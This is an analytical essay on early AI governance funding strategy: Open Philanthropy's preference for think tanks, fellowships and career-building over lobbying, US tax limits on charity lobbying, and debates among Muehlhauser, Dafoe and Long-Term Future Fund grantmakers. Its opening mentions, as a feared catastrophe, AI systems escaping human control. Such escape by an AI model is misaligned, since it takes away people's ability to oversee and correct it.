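# Building government expertise instead of lobbying: the early AI governance strategy and its results

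## What the strategy was and what it was an alternative to

AI governance is the work of shaping the laws, company policies, norms and institutions that determine how people build and use artificial intelligence. Between about 2015 and 2022, a small group of researchers and donors took it up because they feared that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Few governments were interested in that danger at the time. The main funders mostly paid for think tanks, university centres, career advice and the placement of staff in government, rather than for lobbying and public campaigns to get governments interested. They chose this kind of spending, usually called capacity-building, because they expected governments to turn to AI eventually and then need people who understood it.

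### Who did the work, and who paid

AI safety was hardly a field in 2014. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford did almost all the work that year, spending $1.75 million between them. Spending roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and reached perhaps $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some programme on the subject. Most of the new money went to technical research on making AI systems safe, while strategy budgets grew by only about 20% in 2016. These figures are rough and exclude people who worked on near-term AI policy. AI Impacts also found little public outreach, largely because every organisation was "stepping carefully" for fear of framing the issue badly.

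In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, the field had perhaps 400 full-time workers worldwide, with a range of 200 to 1,000, according to *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people...*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. About three quarters of them did technical research. Three separate estimates of the rest, governance researchers and advocates together, came out at 151, 100 and 81. The work took about two days, so the numbers are rough. It also excluded people still training for such jobs, so it left out a good part of what the funders were paying for.

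Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe as the field's main grantmaker. They put its total grants at $330 million by 2023, including those for technical research. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity that looks for the most cost-effective places to donate, and became a separate organisation in June 2017. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its staff investigate and recommend grants, which other bodies pay, most often the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Coefficient Giving (2025) puts its giving across all causes since 2014 at more than $4 billion.

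Open Philanthropy began working on AI in 2015. The following year it estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive by 2036. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that there were few obvious things to do about it. They write that Open Philanthropy didn't know which laws would help and which would do harm, so it chose to fund academic research, new institutions and training for people who wanted to enter the field. The largest early grant of this kind, dated January 2019 in Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, was $55 million over five years to launch a think tank at Georgetown University.

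Other donors contributed, but none did as much to set the field's direction. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as funding a grants programme from 2017.

### Five ways to influence a government

Tax law, and the people who later argued over the strategy, treat the following activities quite differently, so it helps to keep them apart.

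- Research produces reports and experts. Open Philanthropy, for instance, recommended about $2.5 million over two years for the Centre for the Governance of AI, to study the subject and to train newcomers.
- Informal advice means explaining things to officials without asking them for a decision. The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, ran a seminar series on AI for congressional staff, executive-branch staff and some members of Congress.
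- Placement puts trained people on the government's side of the table. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays fellows to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.
- Lobbying asks a lawmaker or official to adopt or reject a specific measure. The Center for AI Policy, which started in 2023, wrote its own draft bill and asked congressional offices to support it.
- Campaigning goes after voters or public opinion. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in the training of the most powerful AI systems, with Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the signers.

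Open Philanthropy's money went mostly to research, advice and placement. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Muehlhauser, its head of AI governance grants, listed research, "field-building", and training and advice for governments and companies. He also listed "research and advocacy" for aims he and his colleagues had come to think useful, so the strategy did not rule out advocacy. But the two examples he gave of this research and advocacy were both written studies on how to gain confidence that an AI system will behave as intended.

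In practice the activities overlap. A fellow in a senator's office may end up drafting the bill, and a committee may ask the researcher briefing it for a recommendation.

### What US tax law allows

The law draws its own line, and draws it around legislation. Under the definition that Chung (2024), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, sets out for Congress, an organisation lobbies when it contacts legislators, or urges the public to contact them, in order to support or oppose legislation. Nonpartisan research generally does not count. Nor does testimony that a legislature has officially requested, or a discussion of broad social issues that leaves specific bills out. Contact with executive agencies on matters other than legislation does not count either, which matters a good deal here, because export rules and executive orders are not legislation. A charity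 that presses the Commerce Department for a new rule is lobbying in the everyday sense of the word but not in the tax sense. (Other lobbying laws, which Chung leaves aside, may still apply to it.)

How much lobbying an organisation may do depends on its type:

| Type of organisation | Lobbying on legislation | Election campaigning |
|---|---|---|
| Public charity, section 501(c)(3) | Limited: no "substantial part" of its activities, or a fixed allowance of at most $1 million a year | Forbidden |
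| Private foundation, also 501(c)(3) | Taxed from the first dollar | Forbidden |
| Social welfare group, section 501(c)(4) | Unlimited | Allowed if it is not the main activity |

A public charity draws its money from many sources. By default it faces a vague test, under which courts weigh how central lobbying is to its work; they have accepted shares of spending between 5% and 20%. It can also opt for a numerical test. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, the allowance is 20% of the first $500,000 of the charity's spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next and 5% of everything above $1.5 million, up to the ceiling. A think tank with a $5 million budget could therefore spend $400,000 a year on lobbying:

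$$100{,}000 + 75{,}000 + 50{,}000 + 0.05 \times 3{,}500{,}000 = 400{,}000$$

A charity that spends more than the limit owes a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if it exceeds the limit by a wide margin year after year. Spending on appeals to the general public is capped at a quarter of the overall limit. Chung cites an estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities have chosen this numerical test.

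Private foundations, which get their money from a few donors or a single family, face much harsher rules. A foundation that spends $100,000 on lobbying owes $20,000 in tax, and another $100,000 if it does not correct the expenditure in time. The IRS's *Lobbying activity of section 501(c)(3) private foundations* calls the tax "so significant that it generally acts as a lobbying prohibition".

A foundation can still support a charity that lobbies. It can make an unrestricted grant even if the charity later uses the money for lobbying, so long as the foundation has not earmarked it for that purpose, according to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*. A grant for a single project may cover only the part of the budget that is not lobbying, according to the IRS's *Specific project grants*. If a $1 million project includes $200,000 of lobbying, the foundation can give up to $800,000.

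A field that depends on foundation money will lean towards research, whatever its members think about strategy. A foundation can pay for a report without owing tax on the grant, but a lobbying campaign needs money from somewhere else. The natural choice for running such a campaign is a 501(c)(4) organization, which may lobby as its primary activity, according to the IRS. But donors generally get no charitable deduction for giving to one, and money already in a foundation is still subject to the foundation's rules.

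Tax law only partly explains why Open Philanthropy funded very little lobbying on AI in these years. The law made lobbying more expensive and more awkward to fund, but Open Philanthropy had deliberately kept that option open. When it left GiveWell, it could have become a private foundation but chose to be a limited liability company. Karnofsky (2017) explained in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that a company could recommend money for 501(c)(4) groups and perhaps even for political candidates, such as sympathetic candidates for district attorney. Open Philanthropy had by then already supported housing advocacy through a 501(c)(4), and its later structure, as described in its *Governance*, includes a 501(c)(4) fund. Its donors were also rich enough to do without the tax deduction.

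### Waiting for a policy window

The plan made sense only if governments would one day start to pay attention. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon offers a well-known explanation of why governments suddenly take up matters they have ignored for years. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, his account divides policymaking into three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see some state of affairs as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often with nobody in power listening. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel and shifts in the national mood. Now and then the three streams come together and briefly open a "policy window" in which a government may act.

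Commons Library, a resource site for campaigners, lists Kingdon's reasons a policy window can close: the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single proposal emerges. Specialists can do something in advance about the last of these. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone has time to work out options from scratch, so solutions may have to exist beforehand. They add that most windows close before anyone uses them.

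Muehlhauser's essay opens with a case that fits this scheme well, although he used it only to show how much technology policy can achieve. In 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, had funded a task force on the danger, and Ash Carter and others wrote its report. Carnegie's president arranged for them to present the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar shortly before publication. Within the year the senators introduced a bill, which Carter helped draft, to pay for securing and dismantling the weapons. As of 2013 the resulting programme had disposed of more than 7,600 warheads.

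That story supports preparation, but it also supports advocacy. Kingdon gave a large role to people he called policy entrepreneurs, who put their time and reputation into pushing a proposal when the moment comes. Carter had the report ready, and he then worked with Senate staff to turn it into law. If everyone involved had stopped at research, the report would quite possibly not have led to a bill. For AI, it was unclear who would push for proposals once the window opened.

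### The Future of Life Institute and other open campaigners

One organisation, the Future of Life Institute, had campaigned in public from early on. The institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark helped to found, spent much of Musk's $10 million on research grants, and its open letter of January 2015 asked for little more than research on making AI safe and beneficial. But in July 2015 it released a letter, signed by thousands of AI researchers, that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, had sought such a ban since 2013.

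The institute also lobbied in Brussels. The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended use, which left it unclear how the law would treat a general-purpose system with no single use. The institute pressed for the law to cover such systems, and the version that passed in 2024 does place duties on their developers. It is hard to say how much the institute contributed to this, because ChatGPT appeared in the middle of the negotiations and would probably have led lawmakers to address these systems anyway. Still, people worried about catastrophic risk were lobbying on a specific bill well before 2023.

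It had enough money to pursue its own strategy. In 2021 it received a gift of cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper, twice the total Open Philanthropy had granted for AI risk up to 2023.

Outside this circle, a larger AI ethics movement raised concerns about bias, surveillance and job losses, and Campos and Schiff credit it with unusual success in getting governments' attention. They describe the catastrophic-risk field as an "elite-led project", closer to the nuclear safety community than to a mass movement such as environmentalism. That description fits the strategy Open Philanthropy funded better than it fits the Future of Life Institute.

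### The cases in order

- 2019: 80,000 Hours publishes its case for careers in US AI policy.
- January 2019: Open Philanthropy recommends the $55 million grant that launches Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).
- From 2021: new fellowships begin to place people with an interest in AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.
- October 2022: the US Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, in rules that later decisions first tighten and then partly relax.
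- 2023: the Center for AI Policy opens in Washington to lobby Congress directly.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI, to which people at the think tank RAND contributed.
- November 2023: the UK government launches its AI Safety Institute.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models, and from 2025 supporters and opponents of regulation put money into elections.

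## Why funders put expertise before lobbying

The funders' reasoning is easier to reconstruct than most because Muehlhauser wrote much of it down. He described Open Philanthropy's grants to a general audience in 2020, and in 2021 he wrote a franker post for readers who already shared his concerns. He had decent evidence for some steps in his argument, but others were close to guesses.

### The nuclear precedent

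Muehlhauser told only one success story at length, that of the Nunn-Lugar programme, which paid for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. He added in a footnote that he was not likening AI to loose nuclear weapons or calling for aggressive arms control. But he also wrote that stories like this "help inspire and inform" the grantmaking, so it matters how much the foundations actually did.

*Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013), hosted on Open Philanthropy's own website, uses memoirs, foundation reports and academic studies to assess what the foundations' money changed. The best evidence that the money made a difference comes from the autumn of 1991, when Senator Nunn and Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, proposed a package of humanitarian aid and help with storing and dismantling weapons. They had to withdraw it because the White House gave them little support and many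 colleagues saw it as foreign aid to the Soviet Union. Ash Carter then presented the foundation-funded report to Nunn and Lugar, and later to a larger group of senators, several of whom changed sides. Within a few weeks of the withdrawal, Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar Act, which contained many of the same provisions. Nunn later spoke of the report's "astounding effect".

Other things changed in those weeks too. Nunn had found a Republican partner in Lugar, and Soviet officials had come to Washington to ask for help. Soskis notes that one doctoral study credits those officials more than anyone else with conveying the urgency. Nunn also didn't need a report to alert him to the danger, because he had met Gorbachev in Moscow that August, just after the failed coup, and had come home convinced that the United States must help keep the weapons under control. Soskis concluded that a similar law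 might have passed without the foundations, though almost certainly not as fast. That speed may have mattered a great deal, because the Soviet Union was about to dissolve.

So the foundations had something ready that a powerful senator already wanted, on a problem that was in the news every day. That is a good argument for preparation, but a narrower one than the short version of the story suggests. Muehlhauser did not identify an AI equivalent of either Nunn or the Soviet collapse.

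One success is also weak evidence of how often such funding works. The Wilson Center notes in a publication on civil society and nuclear risk that many funded projects have had minimal effect on the policies of nuclear-armed states. It adds that as early as the 1990s the Ford Foundation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation withdrew from nuclear security because they saw few chances for charitable money to change policy. W. Alton Jones had funded research on nuclear arms control, so even a foundation close to that success did not expect many more.

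Muehlhauser would probably not have been surprised. Open Philanthropy practises what it calls hits-based giving, accepting many failures for the sake of a rare, very large success, and he wrote that it might never fund anything in AI governance as valuable as the work behind Nunn-Lugar. The bet was reasonable given how large he thought the stakes were. But it is hard to tell whether such a bet has failed, because a long run of grants without results could mean either that the hit hasn't come yet or that the strategy doesn't work.

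### Sign uncertainty

Muehlhauser explained why Open Philanthropy could not tell good laws from bad ones. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. Faster AI development might bring economic growth that makes politics less zero-sum, or it might leave less time to prepare. He called such aims "intermediate goals" because their value depends on how they affect the eventual outcome. He was unsure whether a campaign for them could succeed, and also whether success would have a positive or negative effect, which he called "sign uncertainty".

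He illustrated it with invented numbers. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is

$$(0.4 \times 100) + (0.6 \times 0) = 40$$

which works out at $25,000 per unit. Now suppose that the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and only a 40% chance of doing nothing:

$$(0.4 \times 100) + (0.4 \times 0) + (0.2 \times -100) = 20$$

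Each unit now costs $50,000, even though the grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm. Halving the chance of success would have had the same effect, since a grant with a 20% chance of 100 units and no risk of harm is also worth 20. So a funder willing to back long shots may still turn down a project that could backfire. Muehlhauser wrote that sign uncertainty often pushed a goal below the benefit per dollar that Open Philanthropy required, and that this problem was more common in AI governance than in some of its other areas, such as grants for technical safety research.

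The arithmetic is sound, and as he pointed out it is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but it does not by itself favour training over lobbying. An expert can give bad advice, and a fellow in a congressional office can help pass a bad bill. Open Philanthropy had reservations about the CSET grant, its largest early bet on expertise, and Muehlhauser accepted that there was usually some doubt about whether even the governance work he admired would do more good than harm.

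Expertise differs from lobbying in that a trained person can wait, learn more and then decide what to support, whereas a law is hard to reverse. Muehlhauser did not put a number on this difference, but his example can be extended to do so. If a funder could find out in time whether a project would help or harm, it would drop the harmful cases, and the value would rise from 20 back to 40. Waiting would then be the better choice as long as the opportunity had more than an even chance of surviving the delay. If the funder learned nothing in the meantime, waiting would gain nothing and any opportunities that passed would be lost.

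A lot therefore depended on whether the field was learning, and Muehlhauser's account was discouraging. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he reported that after hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, he had found very little agreement, perhaps less than a few years before. They could not agree on whether faster or slower progress in AI would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. Several people, including him, had tried to settle such questions through research, but he wasn't sure they had got much further. He found agreement harder to reach than in pandemic preparedness, another of Open Philanthropy's areas.

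One reader, who had helped governments with long-term planning, doubted that anyone had seriously tried. The reader thought a serious attempt would have produced lists of plausible goals, scenario exercises or comparisons with how forestry and risk management handle long horizons. People at several research organisations had said that no one was doing such work. The reader also suggested a goal that seemed safe to pursue, making sure the officials in charge of AI would be well equipped to decide when the time came.

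Muehlhauser replied that a fair amount of such work existed but was not public, and that it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already agree with its conclusions. He wrote that there was no consensus even on making government "generically smarter about AI policy", though some of the objectors thought it unimportant rather than harmful. This is striking because Open Philanthropy was funding something close to that. Capacity-building appealed because it was less likely to backfire than a specific law, but people in the field had not agreed on whether it would achieve much.

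Given what was known in 2020, caution about specific laws was reasonable. Muehlhauser had no list of goals to offer then because his views were still changing, and he did not publish a list of policy ideas until 2023. The weakness was that he never said how much knowledge would be enough to act on. He wrote only that Open Philanthropy did not need expert consensus before committing large sums to a goal. Without a clearer standard, the funders could answer any claim that they had waited too long by saying that they still did not know enough.

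### Building influence for an "AI crunch time"

Open Philanthropy was not short of money for this work. Since about 2015, Muehlhauser wrote, it had struggled to find enough good grants to spend as fast as it wanted. He named three bottlenecks:

- Few people shared the outlook behind the grants, known as longtermism, which gives great weight to how the far future turns out. He put their number at a few thousand worldwide. (He started from an estimate of about 6,500 active members of effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, and a survey in which 40% of respondents ranked the long-term future first.) Fewer still had the skills for AI governance.
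- Nobody knew which intermediate goals were worth pursuing.
- It was hard to define research projects that would help to identify those goals and that people without a longtermist outlook could carry out.

These problems made each other worse. Open Philanthropy lacked a clear goal, so it needed people who would choose well in circumstances that nobody could yet describe, and it had reason to look for people who shared its values. With a clear goal, it could have paid anyone who was good at pursuing it, whatever their philosophy. Even so, the great majority of its AI governance grants supported people who, as far as Muehlhauser knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism and might never have heard of it.

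He therefore advised sympathetic readers to give extra weight to career capital, meaning skills, reputation and contacts that would let them do more good later. He said they might spend many years building credibility, "both deserved and perceived", and could help bring in others. He thought those who wanted to work on the big strategic questions should in most cases first get experience in a government or a leading AI company, preferably both.

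The aim of this preparation was to be able to help during what he called an "AI crunch time", a period of one to 20 years in which people might make the decisions that most affect how advanced AI turns out. If one came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to 15 years. He expected technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places to make many of the key decisions, along with technology companies with very large computing resources and perhaps a few semiconductor firms.

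"I won't argue for these guesses here," Muehlhauser added. His guess about who would matter was specific enough to be useful, and it looked good within 18 months, when American officials began restricting the sale of advanced chips to China. His guess about timing was much looser, covering 35 years and applying only if there was a crunch time at all. He also allowed that many of the most important decisions might come beforehand, so hardly anything that happened in the 2020s could have counted against this guess.

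The range was also too wide to plan a career around. Someone who entered government in 2021 would have four years of experience by the start of the range and 39 by its end. An early crunch time would require people who already had standing with officials, while a late one would leave time to start with graduates. The 2022 chip controls and President Biden's 2023 executive order both came before the range began. Still, Muehlhauser called his advice tentative and hoped some readers would do something quite different.

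### Dafoe's case for valuing people over papers

Muehlhauser had explained why a funder might wait, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who led Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, explained why funding research could be a good use of that time. In *AI Governance* (2020), Dafoe proposed an "asset-decision model" with two stages. Research should first produce assets that will later help a chief executive, general, diplomat or head of state make an important decision well. These assets include technical solutions, a shared understanding of the risks, and competent advisers whom the decision-maker trusts.

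People disagree about which assets make research valuable. Under what Dafoe called the product model, research is valuable mainly for its written answers to specific questions. This model suits work such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone knows what the product should be. Under his field-building model, most of the value comes from what research does for the people involved. Research brings in specialists from other disciplines, makes researchers more competent and gives them authority. It also trains junior people, tests them and helps them into jobs. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from assets other than the written product. He thought the product mattered more in technical AI safety, but still accounted for less than half of the value.

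Dafoe favoured building expertise because the details of a future crisis are hard to predict. He thought any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail", although the people who tried to write one would learn a great deal. He compared the problem to the control of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and sketched their political consequences, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard to see early that the world would need some form of global control. When governments tried to agree on a system of control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe, the technical details of bomb-making and the personalities of a few men. Dafoe argued that experts can be useful at such a moment only if they can adapt what they know and already have the trust of the people with power.

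Dafoe also wanted expertise spread widely because he was unsure what kind of danger to expect. If the main threat is a single superintelligent system, it makes sense to concentrate on the few groups most likely to build one. Dafoe took that threat seriously, but he also considered a world of many interacting AI systems, and one where AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. In that last case, the harm might come from greater inequality or a less stable nuclear balance, with no single person to blame and no obvious moment to intervene. Preparing for all these possibilities takes people who know about arms control, competition law and many other fields, and it is hard to reduce to one bill that a lobbyist could promote.

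The nuclear history supports Dafoe only up to a point, since the attempt at international control failed. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, drew on the technical brilliance of people such as Robert Oppenheimer, but by Dafoe's own account Bernard Baruch then distorted the plan and argued for it badly. The experts had done their part, but the plan lacked good advocacy. The case of General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, shows that placing well-informed people near power can also do harm. He used his control of secret information to persuade American decision-makers, wrongly, that their nuclear monopoly would last a long time.

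Dafoe gave no calculation behind the 80%, and he ran an institute that stood to benefit if funders believed it. The figure is best read as an experienced person's opinion. It would be very hard to check, because the value of most of these assets becomes clear only when a decision has to be made. People running a struggling programme can also use it as an excuse, since writing a report makes its author more expert even if no official ever reads it.

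Dafoe qualified the theory in two ways that matter to funders. He thought that producing good papers might still be the best way to build the field, much as governments award science grants on the merits of the research while hoping for wider benefits. He also wrote that the product model fits better as particular problems come into focus, become urgent and "demand a written solution". This implies that funders should move towards concrete proposals as governments start asking for them, but he did not say how funders would recognise that moment.

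### The Long-Term Future Fund dispute

In August 2022, weeatquince's forum post *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* complained that funders were holding back people who were ready to work with governments now. The fund, part of the effective altruism movement, makes grants to improve the long-term future. It covers risks besides AI and is separate from Open Philanthropy, but Muehlhauser joined the discussion, and the grantmakers were unusually open about how they judged policy projects.

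The fund said it wanted to support policy analysis and advocacy, but in its public reports weeatquince could find only one grant for influencing policy, made in 2019 to weeatquince's own project, a group in the UK Parliament concerned with future generations. Staff mentioned at least one more that they had not written up. The fund had also turned down five applicants weeatquince knew of, all of whom had seemed competent: someone at an established think tank, three groups hoping to start something like a think tank, and one group planning a mass campaign. Some applicants had heard that their projects carried serious risks which the fund could not specify, or that an anonymous person had vetoed them. Others had gathered that the fund feared they might succeed and then be hard to shut down. This evidence was circumstantial, as weeatquince admitted, and the fund might have had good reasons in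 each case.

Asya Bergal, who headed the fund, confirmed the main point. The fund regularly supported policy research, she wrote, but set a much higher bar for projects that involved dealing with policymakers, and she could recall only three such grants in the past year. She stood by the higher bar because she thought these projects could do harm in four ways:

- They might push for harmful policies.
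- They might turn an important issue into a partisan one.
- They might leave officials thinking that people who care about the long-term future are off-putting, unrealistic or incompetent.
- They might "take up the space", so that later groups felt obliged to work through them.

She also saw little to gain from many of the projects she had turned down. A lot of them concerned AI, an area where, she wrote, "we don't have very good concrete asks for policymakers". Muehlhauser wrote that he broadly agreed.

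Funders may have partly caused the shortage of good asks. Proposals tend to improve when somebody tries them out on officials, and funders held projects that did this to the higher bar. But weeatquince saw no shortage. A database listed more than 250 proposals for reducing existential risk, and in two years of policy work in Britain, weeatquince had always had something low-risk to ask for, such as caution in the military use of AI.

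Having many proposals doesn't mean that any of them would do much good, though. The two also agreed about AI more than they seemed to. weeatquince thought British AI policy had a "very minimal chance" of reducing existential risk from AI, and preferred policy work on pandemics and unforeseen dangers. weeatquince roughly estimated that AI was about three times as likely to cause a catastrophe, but that policy could deal with the other dangers about six times as easily, so policy work on them would be about twice as valuable. The two disagreed about what the fund had been turning down, since none of the applications weeatquince knew of had been about AI.

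Another commenter responded to each of Bergal's four risks. The commenter argued that bad ideas seldom become law because so many interests compete over legislation, and that having to win over people with other priorities is a good test of a proposal. On partisanship, the commenter pointed to Carrick Flynn, a Democrat with ties to effective altruism and the backing of two of the party's largest donors, who had run for Congress that year without longtermism becoming a party issue. Incompetent advocates would achieve nothing, the commenter said, and one more group would do little to crowd out others because there are so many ways to influence policy.

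Bergal accepted that the first two risks were very unlikely for most grants, but she still defended the others. She replied that officials form an impression of the people they meet whether or not a policy passes, and that in other projects she had seen newcomers hold back because they thought somebody had already claimed the area. Her answer seems right on the third risk, and the Flynn example is weaker than it looks, because he lost the primary and never faced a Republican. But the risks she defended are also the hardest to check, because officials who find a visitor unrealistic will rarely say so in public, and nobody can count the groups that never formed.

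Oliver Habryka, another of the fund's managers, raised a different objection that poses a bigger problem for the strategy as a whole. He wrote that he was probably the manager most sceptical of policy work, and especially of attempts to get smarter people into government. He had seen several such attempts fail, and many people in policy had told him how hard it was to think clearly inside government. Trying to "get our guys into government" also struck him as somewhat uncooperative towards everyone else and bad for the community's own thinking. Nearly all the policy applicants asked the fund not to publish their grants, which he took as some evidence that the work was adversarial.

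In reply, weeatquince said that none of the five applications was anything like that, and Habryka apologised for having implied it. But Habryka's description resembles the career advice and fellowships that Open Philanthropy was paying for. Bergal set a higher bar for people who wanted to talk to policymakers from outside, and Habryka had doubts about people who wanted to join them, so a funder who accepted both views would have little left to fund except research. Habryka gave no examples of the failures he had seen, so it is hard to judge how much weight they deserve. He also wrote that there had been hardly any policy successes for the long-term future. Two months later, the chip export controls gave the strategy's supporters their best candidate for one.

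Several people wondered whether the grantmakers were qualified to judge. One commenter pointed out that the fund's four listed managers all had computer science degrees and no policy experience, and that neither of Open Philanthropy's two AI governance staff had worked in government or a policy organisation. The list was out of date because the fund had hired Rebecca Kagan, who had worked in federal agencies, think tanks and campaigns. Still, the funders had been slow to hire people with policy expertise, even though their whole strategy rested on its value.

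They made up for this by asking outside advisers, and Bergal found that these advisers disagreed surprisingly often about which projects were good. Someone replying for the fund explained that it rarely consulted more than one or two people, but that a negative opinion on a policy grant usually meant no money. Under that rule, if two advisers each independently reject half of all proposals, only a quarter get through.

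weeatquince, who had answered Bergal's list, also complained that in the grantmaking processes they knew of, "the risks of not acting are almost never assessed". They argued that if one group doesn't get a policymaker's attention, another group will, possibly a worse one. They added that funders could miss opportunities like the one the COVID-19 pandemic created, and that funding can make a project safer, for instance by paying for a good communications person.

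In his example, Muehlhauser implicitly values turning the grant down at zero. Suppose instead that turning it down does 10 units of harm on average, because a less careful group gets the meeting. The grant, with an expected value of 20, is then 30 units better than the alternative, and a funder who leaves out those 10 units will reject some projects it should support. Turning down a poor project could also have positive value, if that project would have crowded out a better one, as Bergal feared.

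Bergal answered that the fund had no time to quantify every application and that the ones she remembered rejecting had not looked very promising. She may have been right, but a funder can see when a grant goes wrong and rarely learns what a rejected project would have achieved. One of the five applicants later got money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was then a large donor to such causes. Its results might have provided a test of her judgment, but weatequince did not name the applicant.

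## The 80,000 Hours case for a career in US AI policy

In 2021 Muehlhauser told sympathetic readers that they might spend many years building credibility. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had been giving Americans similar advice since January 2019, when it published Niel Bowerman's *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*. It also hired Bowerman as its specialist on these careers.

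Bowerman expected the US government to be a key actor in how people develop and use advanced AI. One of his main fears was a race to the bottom, in which companies or countries neglect safety to get ahead of their rivals. Governments could help start such a race or prevent one. He thought good outcomes were more likely if more thoughtful people in government understood AI and cared about its long-term effects. In a passage reprinted by Giving Compass, a website for donors, he wrote that he had not seen much evidence of governments engaging with the more speculative long-term risks. So he saw room for hundreds of people to build expertise in jobs that "may one day" let them work on the most relevant areas of AI policy.

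The case rested mostly on conversations. 80,000 Hours listed three senior government officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers, several outside advisers to government, and an unstated number of AI researchers and foundation staff. It also thanked Muehlhauser and Dafoe, among others, and its largest funder is Open Philanthropy. The article is therefore closer to advice for graduates from the same circle than to independent support for the funders' strategy.

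The weakest step in the argument is the claim that putting informed people in government leads to good outcomes. It holds only if these people would make better decisions than whoever would otherwise have the job, and 80,000 Hours concedes that it doesn't know how much being concerned about AI's long-term effects would help someone outperform a typical talented official.

### The odds of reaching a senior post

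In July 2023 the charity revised the article, now titled *Working in US AI policy*. This version contains several estimates of what an entrant could hope for.

80,000 Hours divides the discretionary federal budget by the number of people at each level, which gives about $700,000 a year for every federal employee and $425 million for each of some 4,000 political appointees. (The text puts that budget at $1.2 trillion, but the results match the $1.7 trillion that a footnote gives for 2022.) 80,000 Hours warns that this method counts the same money several times, because it credits the money both to an appointee and to that appointee's subordinates. The results are also a poor guide to AI policy, since some of the most important actions, such as negotiating an agreement to avoid a race, would cost the government very little.

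80,000 Hours next estimates the chance of promotion to the Senior Executive Service, the layer of roughly 7,000 managers just below the political appointees. It calculates that an average federal employee in Washington spends 6% of their career in the service. Nobody spends a whole career at that level, so more than 6% of entrants must reach it at some point. The article doesn't show how it got 6%, and its own figures of 7,000 posts and 370,000 federal employees in Washington give about 2%. Even at 2%, one entrant in ten would reach the service if those who did stayed for a fifth of their careers. The 10% chance that 80,000 Hours assumes elsewhere is therefore plausible, especially for the graduates of top law and policy schools it hoped to attract.

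That 10% determines how many people the path could absorb. 80,000 Hours wanted at least 20 senior people who understood advanced AI, because it expected at least that many senior offices to be involved:

$$\frac{20}{0.10} = 200 \text{ entrants}$$

This was ambitious, since even the highest estimate of the whole AI governance field in late 2022 was smaller.

A person in a senior post would also have to be in the right office when a decision came up, and know what to do. There would also have to be critical junctures, when a choice sets the course for a long time. 80,000 Hours thought it unlikely that all of this would come together, and expected the median entrant to have little social impact. It recommended the path because in rare cases the impact would be very large. It put no odds on these further conditions, but if an entrant with a 10% chance of a senior post then had a 50% chance of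 being in the right office and a 50% chance of knowing what to do, the chance of all three would be 2.5%, or five people out of 200.

Even five people might make a large difference. Most of the mid-level and senior officials interviewed could describe a large good effect they had had, such as saving Americans hundreds of millions of dollars, though 80,000 Hours could not check their stories. They more often took credit for stopping a harmful policy than for starting a good one. This somewhat strengthens the case for placing people in government, because the field lacked a full agenda of good policies, and an official can recognise a bad proposal without one.

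### Routes in, and the risk of doing harm

In 2023, 80,000 Hours ranked a policy or machine-learning job at a leading AI company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, as the first route into US AI policy. It thought these companies mattered more to AI in the short run than the government did, had fewer senior people sharing the influence, and would be easy to leave for a government job later. Next came fellowships that place people in government, followed by postgraduate study of AI policy, work at a Washington think tank, and a job as a congressional staffer. Last were a prestigious master's degree followed by a federal job, and contract work for the government's advanced research agencies. 80,000 Hours advised against entry-level jobs in the executive branch, where promotion is slow.

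Several officials offered a tip of their own: find someone who is rising fast, win their trust and become indispensable to them.

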